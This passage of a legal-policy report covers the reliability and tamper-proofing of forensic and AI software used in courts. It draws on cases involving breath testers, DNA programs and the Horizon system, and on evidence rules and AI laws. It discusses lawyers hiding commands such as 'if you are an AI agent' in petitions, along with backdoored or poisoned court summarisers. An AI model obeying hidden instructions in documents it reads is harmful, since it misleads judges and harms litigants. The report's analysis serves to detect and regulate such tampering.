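The cluster of cases after 12 May also has two possible explanations. The Parauapebas ruling may have given other lawyers the idea of hiding instructions, but it also gave courts and opponents a reason to search for them. The São Paulo petition supports the second explanation, since the lawyer filed it in 2025 and the court found the hidden text only after the ruling.

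### Why 40 filings do not give a rate

Calculating a rate from the STJ's count requires knowing how many filings the court searched. A count of 40 would be 1 in 2,500 if the court searched 100,000 filings, or 1 in 50,000 if it searched two million. Either rate would be too low if the search missed some commands. Far fewer than 40 people could be responsible, because a single firm can copy the same hidden text into every document it produces from a template.

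Sagin expects future audits to find hidden text easily, because Codex, a national archive run by the CNJ, held about 3.6 billion court documents as plain text in 2023. Auditors could search it for phrases such as "if you are an AI agent". But plain text does not preserve colour or position, so a hidden sentence looks the same as the rest of the petition. An auditor would need the original file to show that the lawyer had hidden it.

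A random sample of original filings would provide a better estimate. Software could compare what each page displays with the text stored in the file. Searching only for invisible text would often flag honest filings, because scanning programs commonly place a searchable copy of the words behind the picture of the page. In an honest scan, the displayed and stored words should largely match, apart from recognition errors that a person could check.

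If a court examined 30,000 filings in this way and found 12 with hidden commands, the estimated rate would be 0.04%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.07%. The estimate would cover only commands that readers cannot see.

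## What courts learned from inspecting forensic and accounting software

Faults or changes in a program that produces evidence are harder to find than a hidden command in a filing, because the program's owner usually controls the code, test results and list of known errors. Defendants were asking courts for access to inspect such programs long before lawyers had language models.

Unlike language models, the programs in the best-documented disputes do not depend on billions of weights learned from past examples, so an expert with the source code can read the rules they follow. The Alcotest breath tester applies fixed formulas to sensor readings, and the Post Office's Horizon system kept accounts. New York's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), STRmix and TrueAllele interpret mixed DNA with statistical models that people designed, and STRmix and TrueAllele also run simulations for each sample.

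### The Alcotest breath tester

In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), before the Supreme Court of New Jersey, twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, which police used in most of the state. The device measures the alcohol in each breath with both an infrared sensor and a fuel cell, so two breaths give four readings. If the readings agree closely enough, it reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place; otherwise it prompts for a third breath. A result of 0.08% was enough for a conviction.

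Draeger, the manufacturer of the Alcotest breath tester, at first refused to disclose the device's source code. The retired judge who heard the evidence had to rely on black-box tests, in which technicians give the device samples of known alcohol concentration and check its readings. After four months of testimony, he found the Alcotest reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and an order in *State v. Chun* (2007) let the defendants have the code analysed at their own expense.

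That analysis exposed an error, though Draeger's own expert identified it. The program had set aside memory for four readings, but three breaths produce six. When the second fuel-cell reading was the lowest, the device left it out and reported the next lowest. If the second breath gives 0.082 and 0.079, and the third gives 0.083 and 0.081, the device should report 0.07%, below the limit, but without the 0.079 it reports 0.08%.

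The defence's expert was much more critical of the code. According to *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024), he counted 19,500 errors and believed nine could affect a reading. The court dismissed most of his criticisms as matters of style or theory and found that only the memory error could produce a wrong result. Because the printed reports had recorded all six readings correctly, the court could order the state to recalculate every three-breath result in the pending cases.

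The court was more troubled by a change the state had requested. Version 3.8 accepted readings if the highest and lowest were within 0.01 percentage points or 10% of each other. A lower court then misdescribed this tolerance as plus or minus 10%, which is twice as wide. The director of the state's forensic laboratory knew this was mathematically wrong, but the state had Draeger program the wider range into version 3.11. The director testified that he wanted to match other states and answer criticism that the device required too many third breath tests. Data from two areas using the different versions showed that third tests had almost disappeared under version 3.11. The change also partly hid the memory error, which could occur only in those tests.

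Nobody had broken into the Alcotest. The state authorised the change and Draeger carried it out, but the Supreme Court had never approved the wider tolerance. It refused to let prosecutors rely on a reading alone unless the results met the stricter standard, and it set three conditions for later versions:

- Only Draeger may alter the software.
- Every printed report must show the software version.
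- The state must give the parties, the public and the state bar association notice that identifies each proposed change.

The court ruled that, given what had happened before, a general announcement that the software had been revised would not be enough. But it declined to appoint an independent firm to review later versions. According to *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test*, the state was poorly placed to review them itself because its purchase contract barred it from reverse-engineering the device.

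Five years later, lawyers for twenty defendants argued that the state still had not revised the software as ordered. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reported that the court again upheld the test. The earlier finding concerned the 7110, so when Draeger discontinued that model, the state had to return to court over its replacement, the 9510, in the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham*.

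### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

DNA on a gun or a doorknob often comes from several people. FST compared samples at 15 places on the DNA, each called a locus. A person has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, so a mixture from three people can contain up to six. In small samples, some alleles go undetected and stray ones appear. FST expressed the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio:

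LR = Pr(E | the suspect contributed) / Pr(E | an unrelated person contributed instead),

where E is the observed DNA data. It calculated a ratio for each locus and multiplied them together. A result above 1 supports the prosecution, and one below 1 supports the defence.

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner (OCME) developed FST in 2010. The state's forensic science commission approved it based on a study of 439 mixtures with known contributors. OCME put FST into use in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately, and brought it back in June with changes it did not report to the commission. For years it refused to let defence experts see the code, even under a protective order limiting who could see it and how they could use it.

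A federal judge ordered access to the code in 2016. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who examined it for the defence, found a function that OCME had never disclosed. The function removed a locus from the calculation if the alleles found there made up at least 97% of all alleles at that locus in any of four reference populations. The total should never exceed 100%, but errors sometimes pushed it higher, so OCME discarded any locus where it came close to 100%.

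At such a locus, most people would fit the mixture. A suspect with a rarer allele might not, and the function discarded that evidence without noting it in the report. Suppose the other 14 loci give a combined ratio of 500 and the discarded one gives 0.01. The ratio for all 15 would be 5, which is "limited" support for the prosecution on OCME's scale. Discarding the one locus raises it to 500, or "strong" support.

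Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the function's effect by running OCME's validation samples with it on and off. The function discarded data in 104 of the 439 mixtures, or 23.7%. That result is hard to reconcile with an OCME official's sworn statement in 2017 that the commission did not need to see the change because it "did not affect the methodology of the program".

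The effect on innocent people was less one-sided. Matthews and colleagues compared 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them. The function turned four correct exclusions and one neutral result into false inclusions, but it also turned five false inclusions into correct exclusions. The total therefore stayed at 23 false inclusions in 28,000 comparisons. However, nine were of at least "moderate" strength with the function on, compared with five with it off. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that OCME had meant to disadvantage defendants.

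By 2017, OCME had used FST in about 1,350 investigations. The news organisation ProPublica and a Yale law clinic asked the judge to unseal the code, and ProPublica then published it. OCME phased the program out.

### STRmix and the Queensland cases

Queensland's government laboratory found the best-known STRmix error through ordinary use. It reported the problem to the developers in December 2014, and they corrected the program and told all customers within a week, according to STRmix (2016). The error affected mixtures of three or four people, and only when the analyst assumed that one contributor was known and an unknown contributor could have had the same DNA profile. The developers had thought this combination unlikely and had not specifically tested it.

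Laboratories then rechecked old work. South Australia found that 15 of about 17,000 calculations were affected, and New Zealand found that seven of about 3,700 profiles needed review. The largest change in South Australia reduced a likelihood ratio from about 12.6 million to 500,000, which made the evidence 25 times weaker, although it still pointed strongly to the suspect.

In Queensland, the laboratory reissued 24 expert statements. Press reports and later court briefs put the number of affected cases at 60, but STRmix (2021) replied that the error had changed the results in only some of them. It also maintained that every correction came before trial and that no STRmix error had affected a conviction. STRmix has an interest in that conclusion, but the rechecks in South Australia and New Zealand support its claim that the error was rare elsewhere.

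By early 2021 the developers had counted 14 coding errors in released versions. Users or developers noticed three because of unusual results. Laboratory staff and developers found the other 11 by calculating intermediate results separately and comparing them with the program's. Outside experts inspected the code three times and identified no error that affected its performance, though some of the 14 were present at the time.

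Very long STRmix runs could produce numbers above 2,147,483,647, the limit of a common format for storing whole numbers. Most such runs stopped with an error message, but a few finished with a wrong likelihood ratio. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* records that the developers fixed this error in the 2.3 series, then accidentally undid the fix while making the code more efficient. The error remained from version 2.4 to version 2.7.0.

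### TrueAllele and the order in State v. Pickett

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the state accused the defendant of taking part in a Jersey City shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Conventional DNA analysis had already linked him to a ski mask. The samples from the guns were unsuitable for that method, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company, whose program TrueAllele identified him as a source of DNA on a revolver.

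The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, testified at a hearing on whether the court should accept the method. The defence asked for the source code before cross-examining him. Perlin objected that the code was a trade secret in a market with at least ten rival groups. He also argued that reading it would be impractical, because it had about 170,000 lines and a reviewer reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years.

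Cybergenetics offered to let the defence's expert, again Adams, inspect the code under video surveillance and take notes by hand, with an automatic fine of $1 million for any breach. Adams objected that he could not assess the program without compiling and running it. The company later dropped its demand to keep his notes, but it kept the liability terms and still limited him to pen and paper. The trial judge sided with the state.

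The Appellate Division reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need may examine a new DNA program's code, design documents, test records, bug reports and change logs. A trial judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and any other facts unique to the case. Criminal Legal News reported that the judges wanted the protective order backed by penalties such as suspension of a professional licence or criminal contempt.

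The judges decided only who could examine TrueAllele and made no finding that the program contained an error. Their introduction wrongly stated that analysts had discovered the errors in STRmix after a forced release of its code, though later in the opinion they acknowledged that testing had found those errors first.

### Remote access to Horizon

The sub-postmasters who ran British post offices disputed who could have altered the figures in Horizon, their accounting software. Mondaq's *Building Trust in Software-Generated Evidence in Criminal Justice* describes how Horizon recorded shortfalls that did not exist and how hundreds of sub-postmasters were wrongly accused of theft and fraud. Prosecutors benefited from a legal presumption that computers work properly.

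In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the Post Office's Horizon accounting software, could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had long denied this. The finding disproved an assumption behind the accusations, that only people in the branch could have changed its accounts. It did not prove that a remote change had caused any particular shortfall, since bugs in Horizon could also cause them.

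The experts in that case relied heavily on Fujitsu's own records of known errors and support work, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing. Source code can show that a program allows remote changes, but finding out whether somebody made one in a given branch requires records from the time. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and many more were quashed later.

### Validation studies or access to the code

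Vendors argue that the best test of a program is whether it gives right answers, even if its code is untidy. The New Jersey Supreme Court found considerable merit in this argument. STRmix's record also supports it, because comparing the program's results with separate calculations revealed errors that three inspections had missed. Even Perlin's estimate that a review would take eight and a half years reflects a serious concern, since a reviewer with a few weeks may well miss one bad line among 170,000.

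But testing the program this way requires a copy of it. The laboratories that caught the STRmix errors could run the software on their own samples and see its intermediate results, which a defendant who receives only published studies can't do. If testing is better than reading, that is a reason to let the defence's expert run the program. Cybergenetics' terms did not allow this.

Seven of the 36 TrueAllele validation studies before the court had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. The Appellate Division noted that programmers, like writers, tend to be bad at spotting their own mistakes.

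Validation is also harder for DNA programs than for breath tests. A technician can test the Alcotest on a vapour of known alcohol content. A laboratory can test a DNA program on mixtures with known contributors and count how often it identifies the wrong person, but there is no true likelihood ratio to compare with the program's result. A program could make every ratio ten times too large and still rank guilty and innocent people correctly. The 2024 *Principles* chapter therefore also recommends checks such as stress tests, independent examination of the code and scrutiny of the assumptions an analyst enters.

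The defence's strongest argument is that the version used in a case may not be the one that was validated. Upturn, an advocacy group that filed a brief in *Pickett*, pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used against the defendant was newer than every validation study the state had cited. Such studies can still be evidence about a later version, although defence lawyers sometimes conclude otherwise. For example, FST's undisclosed function did not affect 335 of the 439 validation mixtures, so the original study still described most of the program's results. But without the code, nobody outside OCME could tell which results it still described.

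The trade-secret argument against disclosure is weaker on these facts. STRmix offers its code to defence experts under a confidentiality agreement and still sells the program. In *Pickett*, the state's attorney general conceded that disclosure would not prejudice the prosecution, and the argument was mostly over its terms. Companies have a fair claim to keep their code from competitors, and both sides' proposed orders barred experts with an interest in a competing product.

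### New tests after a change

Programmers track changes with version control, which stores every version of the code and records who changed which lines, when and usually why. It can also give each version an identifier computed from its contents, much like the hash of a model file. If every validation report and every result in a case includes that identifier, a lawyer can check whether the laboratory tested the version it used in the case.

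The simplest test after a change is a regression test, in which the developer runs a fixed set of old inputs through the new version and compares the new results with the old. OCME already had 439 suitable samples. Since the function affected 23.7% of them, rerunning ten at random would have had a 93% chance of including at least one affected sample (1 − 0.763¹⁰).

The STRmix error was much rarer. At South Australia's rate of 15 in 17,000, a set of 439 random cases would have had only a 32% chance of including an affected case, and a developer would have needed about 3,400 cases for a 95% chance. To find rare errors, developers therefore need tests designed around unusual conditions, such as a third breath or an assumed contributor whose profile also fits an unknown contributor. They should also add a permanent test for each error they correct. Such a test would probably have caught the number-limit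 error when it returned in version 2.4.

The table sets out a workable rule based on these cases. It assumes that the developer records every change, however small.

| Change | Before the new version goes into use | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| New layout for the printed report | Rerun the fixed tests and confirm that all results are identical | The laboratory |
| Faster code, a new software library or new hardware | Rerun the fixed tests and explain every difference | The laboratory and the body that approved the program |
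| A new threshold, formula or reference population | Repeat the validation, with extra cases close to the threshold | Also the courts and the defence in pending cases |
| Correction of an error that may have affected results | Test the correction and recalculate past cases | Also anyone convicted on an affected result |

The developer should not decide alone which row applies. OCME classified its change as minor and so never submitted it to the commission, whose members could have asked for the rerun. In New Jersey, the state knew it had widened the tolerance but had no duty to describe the change to the defence until the Supreme Court imposed one.

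Good records also limit the damage when testing misses an error. Some 2.6 versions of STRmix could unexpectedly change a setting used in the calculation, depending on how the computer scheduled its work. The report printed the value used, so an analyst could notice the discrepancy. FST's reports, by contrast, did not show that the program had discarded a locus.

### What an expert needs to examine in a learned model

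When Adams read FST's code, he could identify the line that compared a total with 0.97. Matthews and colleagues could then switch that function off and measure the difference it made. The code that runs a language model has no comparable line that determines how the model treats the defence of limitation, and the same code will run a clean model or a backdoored one.

A litigant who obtained only the source code of the court's summarising tool would therefore learn little about a missing argument. The categories of material in *Pickett* are still useful, but the weights and the data matter more. Besides the records needed to rerun the March summary, an expert would need:

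- the petitions and summaries used for extra training, with a record of who selected them
- the results of every validation test, including failures, labelled by version
- reports of errors and the log of changes
- a working copy of the tool as it stood in March, including the weights, so that the expert can also submit new petitions

The working copy is the hardest of these to replace. Inspecting 170,000 lines of code with pen and paper worked poorly, and it would be useless for the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. The vendor is reasonably concerned that someone could copy the weights, and the training petitions contain details of other people's private affairs. A court could address both concerns by putting the tool on an offline computer under the court's control and letting the expert take away only test results.

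Correcting a learned model also differs from correcting ordinary code. Draeger could enlarge the block of memory without changing the rest of the Alcotest. Retraining a model to stop it omitting one defence may change its answers to unrelated petitions, because training adjusts weights that the model uses for many purposes. Any new set of weights should therefore count as a change of formula in the table, even if the vendor calls it a minor update.

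This problem can arise even without a specialised forensic tool. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case that Mondaq also describes, an expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check a trustee's accounts but could not explain how it reached its figures. The judge eventually questioned the chatbot directly. Such questions can show that a chatbot is unreliable, but not which version the witness used or how it processed the original request.

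Several proposals would settle access to software before a dispute arises. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2021, would have required more rigorous testing of software used in criminal cases, given defendants access to it and removed the trade-secret privilege. The *Principles* chapter suggests that a trusted intermediary could test confidential programs privately, much as regulators test new medicines. This would protect the vendor's secrets, but a general test might not cover the unusual conditions of one defendant's case.

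Mondaq's article, written during a British government consultation on software evidence in 2025, supports a two-stage procedure proposed by Marshall and colleagues. The party relying on the software would first disclose which version it used, which bugs were known at the time, how the program had been calibrated or audited, and whether qualified people operated it. If the disclosure raised doubts, that party would have to show that the output was credible. Under this procedure, a sub-postmaster could have asked for Horizon's error records before trial without first proving that the system was faulty.

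Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, apply similar reasoning to machine-learning systems. They argue that a court can't properly assess an AI tool without knowing its design, training data and validation procedure, and they call for independent validation and admissibility criteria specific to AI. Their account of existing practice is less dependable. They cite *State v. Loomis* as an example of courts rejecting AI evidence for poor documentation, but in that case Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using a proprietary risk score in sentencing, with warnings about its secrecy.

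## What evidence rules and AI laws require

New Jersey's judges set their conditions for notice and access one program at a time, but more general law also applies. Evidence rules determine whether a party may present a program's output in court, while AI laws impose duties on the companies that supply a system and the organizations that use it, even when there is no dispute.

Evidence rules apply only indirectly to the court's summarising tool. A summary that the judge reads in place of a petition isn't evidence, because no party offered it. Nobody therefore has to show that it is reliable before the judge uses it. If the losing side later offers proof that somebody altered the tool, it has to show that this proof satisfies the rules. A DNA report or a breath test, by contrast, is evidence from the start, so the rules apply to it directly.

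### Authenticity and reliability in US federal courts

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in US federal courts, and most states have similar rules. Under Rule 901, a party must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party claims it is. For a machine, the party can do this under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. For example, a technician might explain how a breath tester works and produce its calibration records.

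Rule 702, on expert witnesses, is stricter. The party calling the expert must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

The two standards can lead to opposite results on equally strong evidence. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a log is genuine but accepts that a reasonable jury could find it genuine. Under Rule 901, the judge should let the jury decide. If the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that an expert's method is reliable, Rule 702 bars the testimony.

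Since 2017, two further rules have let a party authenticate electronic material with a written certificate from a qualified person instead of calling a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a process of digital identification confirms the copy. The committee that drafted Rule 902(14) had hashes in mind. Under both rules, the party must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

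### What a hash certificate would prove about a model

The wording of Rule 902(14) does not exclude a file of weights. If a dispute over the summarising tool reached a US federal court, an examiner could copy the model from the server in October, hash the originals and the copies, and certify that the values match. That would authenticate the copy without a witness, and hash matching is mathematically far stronger than the rule requires.

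But the certificate would cover only what was on the server in October. Someone could have installed an altered version in February and restored the original in September, and the certificate would still be accurate. To extend the proof to the March summary, the party also needs a hash from March. If the hash in the signed manifest from the tool's approval matches those from a startup check in March and from October, the same bytes were on the disk each time.

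Even three matching values don't solve most of the problems described in earlier sections. They don't cover the copy of the model in the GPU's memory, the standing instructions, the retrieval base or the program that extracts text from the PDF, unless somebody hashed or attested those too. They also can't reveal a backdoor that was there when the court approved the model, or link the model to the page the judge read. A second certificate, under Rule 902(13), might provide that link by authenticating the audit log, but an employee of the court or the vendor would probably write it, and the losing side would need access to the logging system to challenge it effectively.

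Neither certificate establishes that the summary was any good. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability.

### Proposed Rule 707

US evidence rules are weakest when AI output reaches a jury without an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. No evidence rule squarely prevents this, according to Bellin's abstract, which is reproduced in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Furman's committee also worried about AI output presented without an expert, including facial recognition results offered by a witness who merely "pressed the button".

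According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the committee took up AI in October 2023. It eventually drafted a new Rule 707, which the Capital Area Bar Association printed. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have applied to the same evidence from a witness. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four conditions. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. In June 2025, the committee's parent body voted to publish it for comment, with only the Justice Department opposed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025).

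The proposal drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, pointed out that the term, read literally, covers a computer printout. The American Bar Association considered the rule redundant because the rules on experts already handle complex computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). That objection holds only when an expert testifies, and the draft was about cases where none does.

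A few commentators thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some thought an expert should always be necessary, while others argued that unbiased validation tests could be enough.

Bellin writes that the proposal "did not survive its public comment period". The committee's own records confirm this for the wording it published, but not for the project. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to recommend no action on Rule 707 "at this time" and kept a rewritten version for further study. The rewritten draft:

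- covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated
- ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and allows other proof only in exceptional circumstances
- requires the party offering the evidence to give reasonable notice

The explanatory note to the new draft comes closer to addressing system integrity than any current US evidence rule. Under the note, judges should consider whether developers validated the process in circumstances like those of the case, what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the court should in most cases find its reliability unproven, though validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome this. A defendant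 in New York's FST cases could have used all of these points. However, the draft doesn't expressly require proof that the version used in the case was the validated one, so a lawyer would have to raise that as part of whether the method was reliably applied.

The committee agreed that the rewritten rule would need a second round of public comment, and chose not to start one. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Preliminary Draft Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules*, published in August 2026, proposes changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but does not include Rule 707. The change to Rule 104 matters here because it would state in the rule's text that a party offering evidence must generally prove that the facts on which admissibility depends are more likely than not true. Comments on it are open until 15 February 2027.

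The committee was due to present the rewritten draft to technology experts and lawyers at a symposium in October. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the symposium as a test of whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

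Bellin would fill the gap another way, by treating AI output as hearsay. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them, with many exceptions. Furman's report described the rule as a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with a machine. Bellin replies, in effect, that courts can already use the exceptions to separate reliable statements from unreliable ones when the speaker is absent.

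How courts handled tampering would depend largely on which hearsay exception they applied. The exception for routine business records requires the opposing party to show that a record is untrustworthy. If courts applied it to AI output, the party with the least access to the system would have to show that something was wrong with it.

### Draft Rule 901(c) on fabricated evidence

The committee has a second draft in reserve for deepfakes, meaning fake recordings, images or documents made with AI. Draft Rule 901(c) has two steps. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic. (The report's summary at one point gives this second burden to the opponent, but the text of the draft and its note both give it to the party offering the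 item.)

Furman's committee decided in May that no amendment was needed for now. Courts had reported few examples, and in a survey of federal judges, only fifteen said they had dealt with a deepfake issue. The committee wants the text ready so it can act quickly if that changes, and it planned to discuss the draft at the same October meeting.

The first step prevents a party from forcing an inquiry into every video merely by calling it a deepfake. But it would be hard to meet for someone without access to the original file or the device that made it. The draft would also do little about an altered AI system. A summary from a backdoored model is that model's genuine output, so it is not a fabrication under the rule. If a clerk deleted a paragraph from the summary by hand, the document would no longer be genuine, but generative AI would not have fabricated it, so the ordinary low standard of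 Rule 901 would still apply.

### The English presumption that computers work

In England and Wales, criminal courts presume under common law that a computer was working properly until somebody produces evidence that it wasn't, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Mason's *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) adds that the presumption concerns the time that matters to the case. A prosecutor can therefore rely on a computer-generated figure from March without producing any record of the system's condition at that time.

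Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made computer evidence inadmissible unless the party offering it could show, among other things, that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and a presumption that the computer was working properly replaced it. An opponent can rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that someone without access to the system is unlikely to have the necessary evidence. The sub-postmasters accused based on Horizon's figures were in that position.

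The presumption is also poorly suited to tampering, because a computer that carries out altered instructions is, in one sense, operating correctly. Someone at Fujitsu could have changed a branch's accounts through a remote connection while every machine involved worked as designed. Bringing back section 69 would not by itself remove this ambiguity, because it too concerned whether the computer worked, not whether anyone had changed its data.

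The ministry called for evidence on reform between January and April 2025. In their *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), academics at Northumbria and Leicester, answered that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date. They point to systems that output probabilities, such as biometric identification and tools that write witness statements, and argue that these go well beyond the computerised records the old rules were made for. In *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, addressed the fear that abolishing the presumption would overwhelm the courts. It expected practice to settle quickly on what proof of integrity was enough, after which the burden would shrink.

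In February 2026, a cross-party group in the House of Lords tried to restore section 69 by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption can create "an enormous obstacle for defendants" but objected that the amendment was too broad. Text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency all come from computers, and she argued that proving each one could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She saw a stronger case for change where a conviction rests solely or mainly on a computer's evidence.

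In March the group proposed a narrower text, which would remove the presumption and admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This meets most of the minister's objection, since few defendants dispute the date on a text message and an unchallenged message would need no proof. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House that France requires digital evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and that criminal courts in both countries had kept working. According to Parallel Parliament, he was reading from a letter the minister had sent him.

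The sponsors nevertheless withdrew the amendment. Arbuthnot had the impression from a meeting that the minister would address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He said this leaves in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron asked how anyone harmed by a fault would make their case under the new process "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged" (Parallel Parliament). Procedural rules could help by requiring early disclosure of versions and known errors, even while the presumption stands.

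According to UK Parliament's record, the bill became the Victims and Courts Act on 8 May 2026 without the amendment. The ministry's page on the call for evidence was updated after the change of government later that year, but it still labels the call "closed", which government websites normally replace once there is an outcome. The presumption therefore remains the law.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems before anyone disputes their output. Its strictest requirements apply to uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes AI intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a set of facts. It also includes several law enforcement uses, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence.

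A tool that summarises petitions for a judge seems to fall within the first of these. But the Act exempts a listed system that doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work, and the vendor is the first to assess whether the exemption applies. A vendor could call the summary preparatory, but that argument is weaker if the judge reads the summary instead of the petition, because an omitted defence could then easily affect the ruling.

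Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training) and inputs designed to make the model err. Such inputs plausibly include a command hidden in a petition. Because the article concentrates on third parties, it applies less clearly to a vendor that plants a backdoor itself. It also sets no test that a system must pass, which is sensible given how poorly backdoor detectors perform but leaves a lot to the regulator's judgement.

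Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It does not prescribe the contents of a log in detail, except for remote biometric identification. It does not expressly require the hash of the weights, the random seed or the text of the standing instructions, so a log could comply and still be useless for rerunning the March summary. Under related articles, suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. A court that kept its logs for only six months could delete the record of a March summary in September, a month before the October appeal. A litigant could argue that the system's purpose requires the court to keep them longer.

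A change made after approval is a "substantial modification" if the supplier did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, and anyone other than the supplier who makes such a change takes on the supplier's duties. If the vendor replaced the summariser's model with a cheaper one, it would have to decide whether the switch was substantial. For most listed uses, including those in courts, the supplier also carries out the assessment without an outside body. This resembles the arrangement in New York, where the laboratory classed its own change to FST as minor and never submitted it for review.

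The duties in Articles 12 and 15 do not yet apply to any court's summariser. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed earlier that year, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Systems that public authorities are using before the duties begin have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

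The main reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. A supplier that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty once the European Commission has officially listed that standard. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish by spring 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only that October. Standards on cybersecurity and logging matter more for integrity because they could settle questions that Article 12 leaves open, such as whether a log must identify the exact model version.

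### Brazil's Resolution 615/2025

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) adopted Resolution 615, a set of AI rules written specifically for courts, in March 2025, and it took effect that July. The resolution sorts the judiciary's AI into risk levels and bans the worst uses. Tools that weigh evidence or draw conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts are high-risk and need closer assessment and monitoring. Tools that produce supporting text are low-risk when a judge supervises the work and settles the final version.

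The summarising tool would probably be classed as low-risk in Brazil, although the EU might treat it as high-risk. The Brazilian classification depends on judges actually supervising the tool, and the CNJ has warned that supervision can become a formality under a heavy caseload. It would be safer to classify the tool by how judges use the summaries in practice than by how the court says they should.

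The resolution's general principles include auditability and the ability to contest results. When a judge uses generative AI to help draft a decision, mentioning it in the text is optional, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. Systems must be auditable in a practical way, but the resolution does not require unrestricted access to source code. The lack of such a requirement matters less for a language model, whose code reveals little about its behaviour, than it would have for FST.

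Resolution 332 of 2020, which the new one replaced, had an unusually direct integrity rule. It required systems to prevent anyone from altering data between its receipt and its use in training, and to keep a copy of each model's training data. If a court had followed that rule, an investigator who suspected poisoned summaries could at least have examined the examples used to train a particular version. The rule would not have exposed examples that were poisoned before they arrived.

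None of these requirements gives the losing party a procedure for challenging a suspected alteration, and the court itself holds the automatic record. The party has to raise the issue through the ordinary rules of procedure, which assume a dispute between two parties, not between a party and the court.

### Who must show that the system was not altered

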